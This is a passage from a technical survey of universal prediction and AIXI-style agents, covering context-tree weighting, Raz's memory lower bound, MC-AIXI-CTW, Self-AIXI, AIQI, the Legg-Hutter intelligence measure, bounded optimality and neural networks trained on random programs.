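The guarantee compares the predictor only with context trees of depth at most $D$. Suppose $D=32$ and the data repeat a run of 41 zeros followed by a single 1, a sequence that a short program can print in full. In each repetition, the last 32 bits are all zeros ten times, and a 1 comes next only one of those times. The predictor can learn this frequency of one in ten but not the position of the 1, so it loses about 4.7 bits per repetition, or about 112,000 bits over a million symbols.

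Willems later removed the depth limit. According to data-compression.info, this version compresses data down to the entropy of their source, with probability 1, if the source is stationary and ergodic (roughly, its statistics stay the same and any long sample reveals them). It would learn the run of 41 zeros. But it would presumably still treat the binary digits of π as coin tosses, because no stretch of earlier digits seems to help predict the next one. By Putnam's argument, both versions also fail on sequences that take only slightly longer to compute than the versions' own predictions.

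Context trees can also represent a simple rule very inefficiently. Suppose 20 random bits are followed by one that shows whether they contain an odd number of ones. A program can predict that last bit by counting the ones, but a context tree needs about a million leaves, because changing any of the 20 bits changes the answer. It also has to learn each leaf separately.

### When memory is the limit

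A learner that suspects such a rule, but does not know which bits it involves, can find them by solving equations. This takes memory, and *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that the memory requirement is unavoidable. In Raz's problem, $x$ is a secret string of $n$ random bits. Each sample consists of a random $n$-bit string $a$ and a label, which is 1 if $a$ has an odd number of ones in the positions where $x$ has a one, and 0 otherwise. Each sample is therefore one linear equation about $x$.

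For $n=1{,}000$, a learner can store slightly more than 1,000 samples and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which takes about a million bits of memory. Alternatively, it can test one candidate for $x$ at a time, which takes little more than 1,000 bits. A wrong candidate fails half of all samples, so the learner can discard it quickly, but there are about $10^{301}$ candidates, and testing them takes about as many samples.

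Raz proves that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory (40,000 bits for $n=1{,}000$) needs a number of samples exponential in $n$. The theorem doesn't give an explicit growth rate, so it doesn't imply a particular number of samples for $n=1{,}000$. A form of elimination that uses less memory needs about $n^2/4$ bits, so the memory requirement is quadratic in $n$.

Raz's theorem requires no unproved assumption, unlike the cryptographic limits on universal prediction. It allows the learner unlimited computation between samples, but the learner cannot reread a sample it has not stored. Ordinary algorithms can reread their input, so the known trade-offs between time and memory for them are much weaker.

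The main idea of the proof is easiest to see for a learner whose memory always holds a set of equations about $x$. To reach a particular memory state with many equations, the learner must receive a number of samples proportional to $n$ that fit those exact equations. Each such sample is exponentially unlikely, so the probability of ever reaching that state is about $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant $c$. A learner with much less than $cn^2$ bits of memory has far fewer than $2^{cn^2}$ states, so it is unlikely to reach any state with that many equations. The harder part of the proof shows that every other learner behaves approximately like one of this kind.

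A learner with too little memory cannot predict the next label noticeably better than chance either. It therefore loses about one bit per label, for exponentially many labels, while the regret of $M$ on the whole sequence is only about $n$ bits. Raz uses this to build an encryption scheme in which two people who share $x$ can use each label to hide one bit of a message. An eavesdropper with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory learns practically nothing, however fast their computer is.

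*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) later extended the result, reporting that the same lower bound holds when $x$ has few ones. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal proved in 2019 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than $n^{1.5}$ needs a number of samples exponential in $\sqrt n$, even if it goes through the samples twice.

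### MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXI's formula contains a sum over programs and a tree of possible futures. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced the sum with context trees and the full tree of futures with random sampling. The resulting agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

The agent encodes its actions and percepts as bits and uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. In the experiments, the contexts were 32 to 96 bits long. Action bits are part of the context, but the agent never adds them to the counts, so the trees learn what follows an action without learning to predict the action.

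For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in computer Go. In each simulation, it imagines one possible future by choosing an action, drawing a percept from the context trees, choosing another action, and so on up to a fixed horizon. It then adds the total reward to its running averages for the choices it made. At a point it has reached $T$ times before, including $T_a$ times when it tried action $a$, it chooses the action with the highest value of

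$$\text{average reward of } a\;+\;C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose $C=1$ and one action has averaged 0.6 over 80 simulations while another has averaged 0.4 over 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.88, so the agent tries the second action again in case its low average was bad luck. Beyond the part of the tree that it has stored, it acts at random.

As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values a full search would give. During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees as if the imagined percepts were real, and reverses the updates afterwards. Its plans therefore account for what it would learn along the way.

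In the hardest test, a version of the video game Pacman, a full search only four cycles ahead would have about $2\times10^{31}$ end points, while the agent used 500 simulations per move.

Veness and colleagues let the agent explore each domain, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. The table shows what the agent needed to play near-optimally on an eight-core workstation with 24 gigabytes of memory.

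| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
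| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and one with a tiger (a penalty of 100). Listening carries a penalty of 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85 percent of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the best possible average reward against the test opponent is 1/18 (about 0.06). The tic-tac-toe opponent moves at random.

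Veness and colleagues found that the agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learning agents in every comparison they ran. They also tested a simpler planner that averages the results of random futures for each next action without building a tree. It did nearly as well in most domains, but in Extended Tiger its average reward was −0.97, compared with 3.97 for the tree-building planner. Most of these tests therefore measure how well the agent learns a model more than how well it plans.

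In Pacman, which has about $10^{60}$ states, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score was still rising with more experience and more simulations.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, considered these results an answer to critics who had called AIXI only a theory, and stressed that the agent learns games without being told the rules. The experimenters did help the agent by setting its context depth, planning horizon and exploration schedule for each domain.

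The exploration schedule made the agent act at random, often at first and then less and less. AIXI needs no such rule because it plans to the end of its life. In the earlier two-button example, where experimenting is worthwhile only with at least three cycles left, an agent that always plans two cycles ahead would never try the uncertain button, however long it lives. Veness and colleagues regard the need for an exploration rule as one of the agent's two main limitations. The other is its set of hypotheses, which they consider unrealistic for images or sound.

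They argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifetime, planning horizon and number of simulations grow, provided the environment depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, has stable statistics and allows recovery from every mistake. They concede that the argument is not completely rigorous.

### Sampling programs instead

Another way to approximate AIXI is to keep programs as hypotheses and sample from them. Veness and colleagues mention Pankov's 2008 algorithm, which draws programs at random according to their universal prior weights. This keeps the generality that context trees give up. But plain sampling finds a particular 40-bit program only about once in a trillion draws, so without some way to direct the search, it is no faster than trying every program.

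Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, proposed sampling recurrent neural networks, which can imitate Turing machines, using techniques for estimating the probabilities of rare events. A network always produces some output on time, so the agent doesn't need to solve the halting problem or use the validity proofs of AIXItl. But the suggested number of samples doubles with each extra parameter, and Di Franco left the experiments for a second part.

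Seven years later, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter surveyed and experimented with AIXI and related agents in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. More recent implementations have mostly kept the context trees and tried to reduce the planning.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans from scratch after every percept, which wastes most of the work it did in the previous cycle. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent that learns from its past choices instead. Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, with which it predicts its own actions. After a history $h$, the two agents choose

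$$\text{AIXI: }\arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a)\qquad\qquad\text{Self-AIXI: }\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Both formulas give the expected future reward after action $a$. AIXI computes it for optimal behaviour from then on, which requires a maximum at every later step, while Self-AIXI uses the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicts and takes only one maximum. Each choice Self-AIXI makes is new evidence about how it behaves, and its predictions of itself improve along with its behaviour.

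Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between stopping, for a reward of 0.6, and going on to a second choice between two buttons, one with a reward of 1 and the other with no reward. AIXI goes on at once if it knows the environment. Self-AIXI might begin by expecting to press each button half the time. It would then estimate the value of going on at 0.5 and stop. If it did go on, it would press the button with the reward of 1. With the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate, observing this choice once would raise the estimated value of going on to 0.75, and it would never stop again. But it never observes this choice because it always stops first.

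Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's if, roughly, the agent's shortfall from optimal play after any action it might take is not much larger than its shortfall along the path it actually follows. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also derives convergence under suitable conditions, and argues that the agent tends to seek states that keep many options open.

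Wyeth objected that the assumptions in the 2023 proof were unjustified. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, repairs the proof by making the agent act at random in a small fraction of cycles. In the example, the agent would sooner or later go on and discover what it does there. Because the agent never stops making random moves, it only comes close to optimal play. The new proof also requires the agent's mixture to include its own policy.

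In experiments with context trees and Monte Carlo tree search, Catt and colleagues found that an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

### AIQI: predicting returns

Self-AIXI still has to predict percepts. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and predicts only its return, a weighted sum of future rewards in which each reward's weight is the previous one's multiplied by a fixed factor $\gamma < 1$. AIQI estimates the expected return of each possible action from the returns that followed it in similar situations, and takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability $\tau$, it acts at random instead.

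A return is not known until its rewards have arrived, so AIQI counts only the next $H$ rewards and rounds the result to one of $M$ levels. The latest returns are still incomplete whenever AIQI makes a prediction. It therefore rotates among $N$ predictors, with $N$ at least $H$. Each predictor handles only every $N$th cycle, so the return from its previous turn is complete by its next turn.

The main theorem is that for any $\varepsilon>0$, one can choose these numbers so that, with probability 1, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from its current position. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is enough to look 66 cycles ahead, distinguish 1,000 levels, use 104 predictors and act at random once in a thousand cycles. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, has this property for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

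This does not make AIQI the safer choice. The theorem compares AIQI with the best performance still possible, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can easily meet that standard. If one of two buttons is fatal, an agent that acts at random once in a thousand cycles will survive for about 2,000 cycles on average. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker goal for Self-AIXI partly because agents with such strong guarantees are certain to die eventually.

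AIQI can also undervalue an action when its history comes from a less capable policy. Suppose the reward is 1 if the agent completes a task, 0 if it starts and fails, and 0.2 if it never starts. If the other policy completes only a tenth of the tasks it starts, AIQI learns to expect a reward of 0.1 from starting and declines, even though it could complete every task. AIXI would work out from a model of the environment that completing the task is possible. Kim and Lee use a similar example to prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, is not self-optimising.

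They also built a version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. For the same running time, AIQI earned more reward in all three, because it needs no simulations. MC-AIXI-CTW had only 40 to 200 simulations per move in this comparison, but it can reach optimal play with far more computation.

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's hypotheses include the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's behavior, and therefore on the predictors themselves. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Self-AIXI needs a similar assumption about its mixture of policies. Both agents remove the tree of futures from AIXI's formula but still need unlimited computation for induction. Context trees make induction fast, but the returns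 of an agent that keeps learning may not follow any context tree of fixed depth, and the theorem does not apply if they don't.

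## Defining intelligence for agents with limited computation

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence does not include how much computation an agent uses, but whether AIQI or MC-AIXI-CTW is more intelligent depends on whether we count it.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this into a formula. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

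$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. The AIXItl theorem ranks programs by the ratings they give themselves, but this measure ranks them by reward.

The formula orders simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. An agent that records which reward usually follows each observation does better than both. It still fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for changing its action from one cycle to the next. An agent with a longer memory can learn to do this. AIXI has the highest possible score, since it maximises this weighted sum.

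$V_\mu^\pi$ depends only on which action follows which history, and the environment waits for each action. A program that computes for a million years before every move therefore scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately. Legg and Hutter defend this choice, arguing that resource limits in a definition of intelligence are either superfluous or wrong. The limits are superfluous if physics already imposes them on every machine. They are wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue that we would not call a rat with human-level learning more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

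The rat example fits the everyday meaning of "intelligence". The claim that limits are unnecessary is weaker, because a physical limit on speed can lower an agent's score only if the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency, the intelligence achieved per unit of computation, as a separate and important goal.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to the regret of Solomonoff's predictor, but it can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose one machine gives 99.9 percent of the weight to an environment in which pressing left first leads to the highest reward forever and pressing right first leads to none. Every agent that starts with left scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. A second machine that gives the same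 weight to the environment with the buttons swapped reverses this ranking.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that such choices can also ruin AIXI. Their indifference prior comes from a machine that uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions, flipping an action when the corresponding bit is 1. Since those bits are random, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does, so an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles has no reason to prefer one action over another.

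The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing forever once it deviates. Now give AIXI the mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the threatening environment $\nu$ keeps 99 percent of the weight. Deviating yields a value of at most about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI will do the same, although tossing a coin would be right half the time.

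An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score almost as low as possible on a Legg-Hutter measure based on another. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score nearly the maximum for some choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI's Pareto optimality is trivial in the class of all computable environments, because every policy has it. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment.

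One reply is to require a natural machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the universal machine with the fewest states. Markus Müller tried weighting each machine by how briefly the others can imitate it, but proved that no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short prefixes. The dogmatic machine needs only about 7 bits to imitate the original when $\varepsilon=0.01$, but the original needs a prefix that describes $\pi$ to imitate the dogmatic machine. The rule would therefore exclude complicated dogmas but not a simple one such as doing nothing, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

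Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The dogmatic prior shows that the choice can matter for AIXI if its own machine is a bad one. Extra exploration removes AIXI's dependence on the machine in the long run, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on randomly drawn hypotheses. But exploring agents may take actions they expect to be disastrous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still treat Universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

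*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another objection, that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. But there are so many of these more complex environments that their combined weight need not be tiny, and that weight too depends on the machine.

### A test that samples environments

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the measure into a practical test by choosing a specific machine and sampling programs to run on it. The machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, extended with an instruction that writes a random symbol. Each environment is a program made of random symbols that reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward and an observation. Short programs are sampled more often, so the average score over the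 sample needs no further weighting.

Since no test can identify every program that runs forever, Legg and Veness discarded those that used more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90 percent stayed within the limit. They also discarded programs that never read the agent's actions or never produced output. They ran each remaining program twice, once with all rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. Comparing agents on the same programs prevents one from scoring higher just because its sample was easier.

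The agents included one that acts at random, simple learners that keep statistics on each action, and MC-AIXI-CTW, which scored highest. Legg and Veness accept that another language could change the results. A machine based on Lisp, for example, would favour agents that are good with lists. The limit of 1,000 steps applies to the environments, and the score doesn't account for how long an agent computes.

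### Bounded optimality

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard under which time passes while the agent thinks. A given machine $M$ runs the agent's program one step at a time. At each step it reads a percept, updates its memory and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing yet. Let $V(l,M,\mathbf E)$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf E$ with known probabilities. A bounded-optimal program is

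$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E),$$

where $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. Perfect rationality would require the maximum over all policies, including those that no program can carry out in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time.

Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one must be the best. However, the designer still has to choose a prior over environments.

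Russell and Subramanian solved the problem completely for programs that run a list of decision rules in order. Each rule takes a known time and gives an answer of known average quality. When a deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer so far. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that finishes before it. If an answer loses a fixed amount $c$ of value every second, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus $c$ times its running time. If the deadline is unpredictable, it can be better to run several rules, starting with a quick one in case the deadline comes early.

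Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the postal codes on letters. A neural network that runs for $t$ seconds reads a code correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$, which is about 59 percent for one second and 93 percent for three. The next letter arrives at a random time, and the machine must then send the current one to a bin. They computed the best sequence from 40 networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. At six letters a minute, the sequence achieved about 7 percent more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. Its performance hardly changed when arrival times became more irregular.

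This calculation was quick because a better answer never needs a worse one after it, so the rules can go in order of quality. For richer sets of programs, Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve. They therefore define a weaker version that allows a constant speed-up. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value of $l$ in any environment of complexity $n$. Program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant $k$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

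$$V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n),$$

where $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. An ordinary algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor is a special case.

One program can meet this standard for every deadline at once. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, always keeping the best result. If the component programs are strictly optimal, a machine four times as fast is enough, because at any moment the last completed program was designed for a deadline of at least a quarter of the faster machine's elapsed computing time. Levin search also doubles its time limits, but it must find its programs, whereas here the designer supplies them. The weaker standard has the usual defect of ignoring constants, which Russell and Subramanian acknowledge by saying they would be satisfied unless $k$ were enormous.

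### Choosing what to compute next

An agent can also use metareasoning, which means deciding which computation to do next while it deliberates. Good called such an agent rational if it maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by deliberating. A computation has value if it may change the agent's choice, as computing the digit may change the gambler's.

Suppose a chess program estimates a winning chance of 0.60 for one move and 0.55 for another. One more second of analysis would raise the second move's estimate to 0.75 with probability 0.2, and otherwise lower it to 0.50. The program would change its choice only in the first case, so the analysis raises its expected winning chance by $0.2\times0.15=0.03$. It should do the analysis if losing a second on the clock reduces its winning chance by less than that. Analysing a third move, whose estimate could rise only from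 0.30 to 0.40, has no value because the program still wouldn't choose it.

These calculations also take time, which could lead to the infinite regress that MacFie described. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Practical systems stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation, such as a fixed limit on how far to search. Russell and Eric Wefald found a way to prepare parts of the estimate in advance, so that a program can judge individual computations quickly. No one has shown that such approximations are the best possible.

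Bounded optimality avoids the regress much as MacFie does, by ranking whole programs and counting any time they spend on metareasoning. A program with a crude rule for when to stop computing can be optimal if every more careful rule would lose more from the extra time than it gained. The designer must still find the optimal program, and the definition gives no general method for doing so.

### Programs that the environment runs

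Bounded optimality assumes that the designer knows the machine and that nothing in the world can alter it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in 2012 with a definition called space-time embedded intelligence. The environment stores and runs the agent's program, and it may slow the program down, change it or delete it. The best agent is the program of at most $l$ bits with the highest expected utility under a chosen distribution over environments.

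The only explicit limit is on the program's length. Computing time matters because other events happen while the program runs. In Soares's game, where heat from computing can destroy the prizes, a program that overheats the box scores badly even though the definition has no rule about heat. The definition still requires a prior over environments, which must now also describe how computers in those environments work. Like bounded optimality, it specifies the best program but gives no method for finding it.

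Ben Goertzel's efficient pragmatic intelligence, from 2010, divides an agent's performance for each environment and goal by the computational resources it used. It weights environments and goals by their practical importance instead of $2^{-K}$. This gives a single number without modeling deadlines, but an agent that performs badly can still score well if it uses few enough resources.

### Counting the results of earlier work

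None of these scores separates an agent that solves a problem from one that looks up a stored answer. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes this distinction by fixing three things: the agent's stored state $r$, the length $\lambda$ of any extra help it receives, and the work it may do. The least work needed to reach performance level $q$ is

$$w_r(q,\lambda)=\min\bigl\{\mathrm{Work}(r,p)\;:\;\ell(p)\le\lambda\text{ and the output reaches }q\bigr\},$$

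where $p$ is the help. The set of levels an agent can reach within a given amount of work is its grasp of the task. One agent's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every level the other can with no more work. Sunehag proposes dominance across a broad family of tasks as a view of intelligence based on efficiency.

The limit on help matters because a hint can replace computation. If a program must find a secret 20-bit string by testing candidates, the worst case takes about a million tests. A hint that gives ten of the bits reduces this to 1,024 tests, and a hint that gives all twenty reduces it to a single test.

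For agents that sample answers at random, the comparison also fixes a required reliability. If one agent succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 40 percent, the first needs 22 attempts to reach 90 percent reliability and the second needs 5, assuming they can recognise a correct answer.

Stored information can be a table of results, such as solved chess endgames, or a short method. An example of a short method is a shortcut for updating a row of bits, where at each step a bit becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. Computing one bit after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But the final bit is 1 exactly when the original bit differs from the one 1,024 places to its right, because the effects of the bits in between cancel. A program that uses this fact can scan the row once and make one comparison. Sunehag counts the work of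 discovering the shortcut separately, as the depth of acquiring the ability.

A work-bounded agent must decide how much of its budget to use on the current task and how much on resources for later ones. Suppose a table takes 1,000 units of work to build and 5 units per task to maintain, and saves 30 units on each task. The agent needs 40 tasks to recover the work of building it, so an agent judged on a single task would never build it. Choosing what to build and keep also uses part of the budget. This setting is closer to a real agent's situation than the Legg-Hutter measure is, but the value of a stored result depends on which tasks will follow, which an agent rarely knows. A routine that saves work on a set of training tasks may be useless on later ones.

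### One task, several rankings

Suppose a slow program answers a question in 8 seconds and is right 90 percent of the time, while a fast one takes 2 seconds and is right 60 percent of the time. A third guesses in a tenth of a second and is right 10 percent of the time. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a late answer scores nothing. The table also includes a fourth program, which runs the fast one and then the slow one.

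| Program | Score if the environment waits | Score with the deadline | Same, on a machine four times as fast | Accuracy per second, original machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Fast | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Guess | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

In the Legg-Hutter measure, the environment waits for the agent to act, so the slow program scores higher than the fast one on any machine. Bounded optimality ranks the fast program higher on the original machine and the slow one higher on the faster machine, where running both ranks higher still. A simple ratio of accuracy to time, similar to Goertzel's measure, ranks the guesser highest.

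Neither program dominates the other by Sunehag's standard. The fast program reaches 60 percent accuracy with less work than the slow one, but it cannot reach 90 percent however long it runs.

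## Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Most of the computation behind a neural network's answers takes place during training, which adjusts the network's weights over millions of examples. Afterwards, the network makes each prediction with a fixed number of operations. In Sunehag's terms, the weights are a stored result. Some researchers imitate Solomonoff's predictor by training a network to predict the outputs of random programs, so that it learns to average over programs without searching through them.

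### How training produces a Bayesian mixture

On the toy machine from the first section, programs A, B and C turn up in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. All three outputs begin with 111. A's output continues with a 1, and the other two continue with a 0. If we run the machine on random input many times and keep the outputs, about 32 out of every 41 will have 1 as their fourth digit.

A network predicting this symbol minimizes its average log loss by giving 1 a probability equal to its frequency, 32/41. The loss is then 0.76 bits, compared with 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 1.01 bits at 0.95. Because 32/41 is also A's share of the weight after 111, the network makes the same prediction as a Bayesian who knows the programs and their weights, although it has seen only outputs.

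In general, let $\xi$ be the mixture of all sources in the training data, each weighted by how often it turns up. The average log loss of a network $\rho$ on whole sequences is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x)\bigr]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

No predictor can avoid the first term, the entropy of the mixture. The second is the network's excess loss, which is zero only if the network predicts exactly as the mixture does. Training can therefore reduce the average loss only by bringing the network's predictions closer to the mixture's. If the data come from a universal machine fed with random bits, the mixture is a version of $M$.

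In practice, the network's size limits which predictors it can represent, and training may not find the best of them. The network also performs the same number of operations per symbol however long the original program ran.

If one-way functions exist, no feasible network can predict the output of every short, fast program, but this hardly affects the average loss. A pseudorandom generator with 200 bits of code has a weight of about $2^{-200}$ in the mixture, so treating its million output bits as coin tosses adds less than $10^{-54}$ bits to a network's average loss.

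### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks on the output of a universal machine. They compared five designs, each in three sizes. The first was a plain recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from symbol to symbol. The second and third added a stack or a tape to this network as memory. The fourth was the LSTM, a recurrent network with a more durable internal memory, and the fifth was the transformer, which can look back at all earlier symbols. Training ran for 500,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of 256 symbols, for a total of 64 million sequences.

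| Training data | Benchmark | Result on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees | Context-tree weighting, the exact optimum | Large transformers and LSTMs matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | Large transformers did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | An upper limit on the optimal loss | All networks did better than the limit, and larger ones did best |

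The first row is the clearest evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture, because the optimum is known. The large transformer's predictions nearly matched those of context-tree weighting, a method it had to learn from samples, but context trees are a narrow class of hypotheses.

For the random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a variant of BF, the language in Legg and Veness's intelligence test. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Calculating the true mixture over these programs is infeasible, so the benchmark was the log loss implied by the prior probability of a single program, a shortened version of the one that generated the sequence. Beating this benchmark is not trivial, since the networks never saw that program. But many other programs print the same sequence and add to its probability, so the optimal loss is lower than the benchmark, and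 the experiment does not show how close the networks came to that optimum.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Sampling programs from a non-uniform distribution raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this sampling preserves universality, because the outputs exactly follow the universal distribution of some other universal machine. Choosing how to sample programs therefore amounts to choosing the reference machine.

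Networks trained only on program outputs also did somewhat better than chance on the other data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, with a small gain in accuracy, and LSTMs transferred best to the context trees. The transformers failed on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. On the context-tree data, the LSTMs performed best on these longer sequences.

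### Data from random networks and from self-play

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the random programs with random neural networks. The method starts with a store of sequences, half made of random characters and half made of a single repeated character. It repeatedly draws an LSTM with random weights, feeds it sequences from the store and puts the outputs back. A transformer trains on samples from the store. Although passing noise through a computation cannot add information, it can add structure that a bounded observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues measure this structure as epiplexity.

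Bloem proves that each further round of processing gives a distribution that dominates the previous one. A sufficiently large random LSTM has a positive probability of carrying out one step of a universal machine, so $n+2$ rounds dominate the output of that machine after $n$ steps. But the guarantee weakens quickly as $n$ grows. If one draw in a thousand produced the right LSTM, imitating 1,000 steps would add about 10,000 bits to the regret bound.

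Bloem tested the transformer on six simple datasets without any training on them. Guessing at random among 256 characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character. The transformer did better than that on all six, and its results improved with size. On some datasets it also beat a simple model that predicts from counts of which characters have followed the last few, up to five. It did not beat this model on some artificial sources, even though they were designed to have a better solution. Networks first trained on the random data then learned real data, including natural language and code, faster and generalised better than networks without that training.

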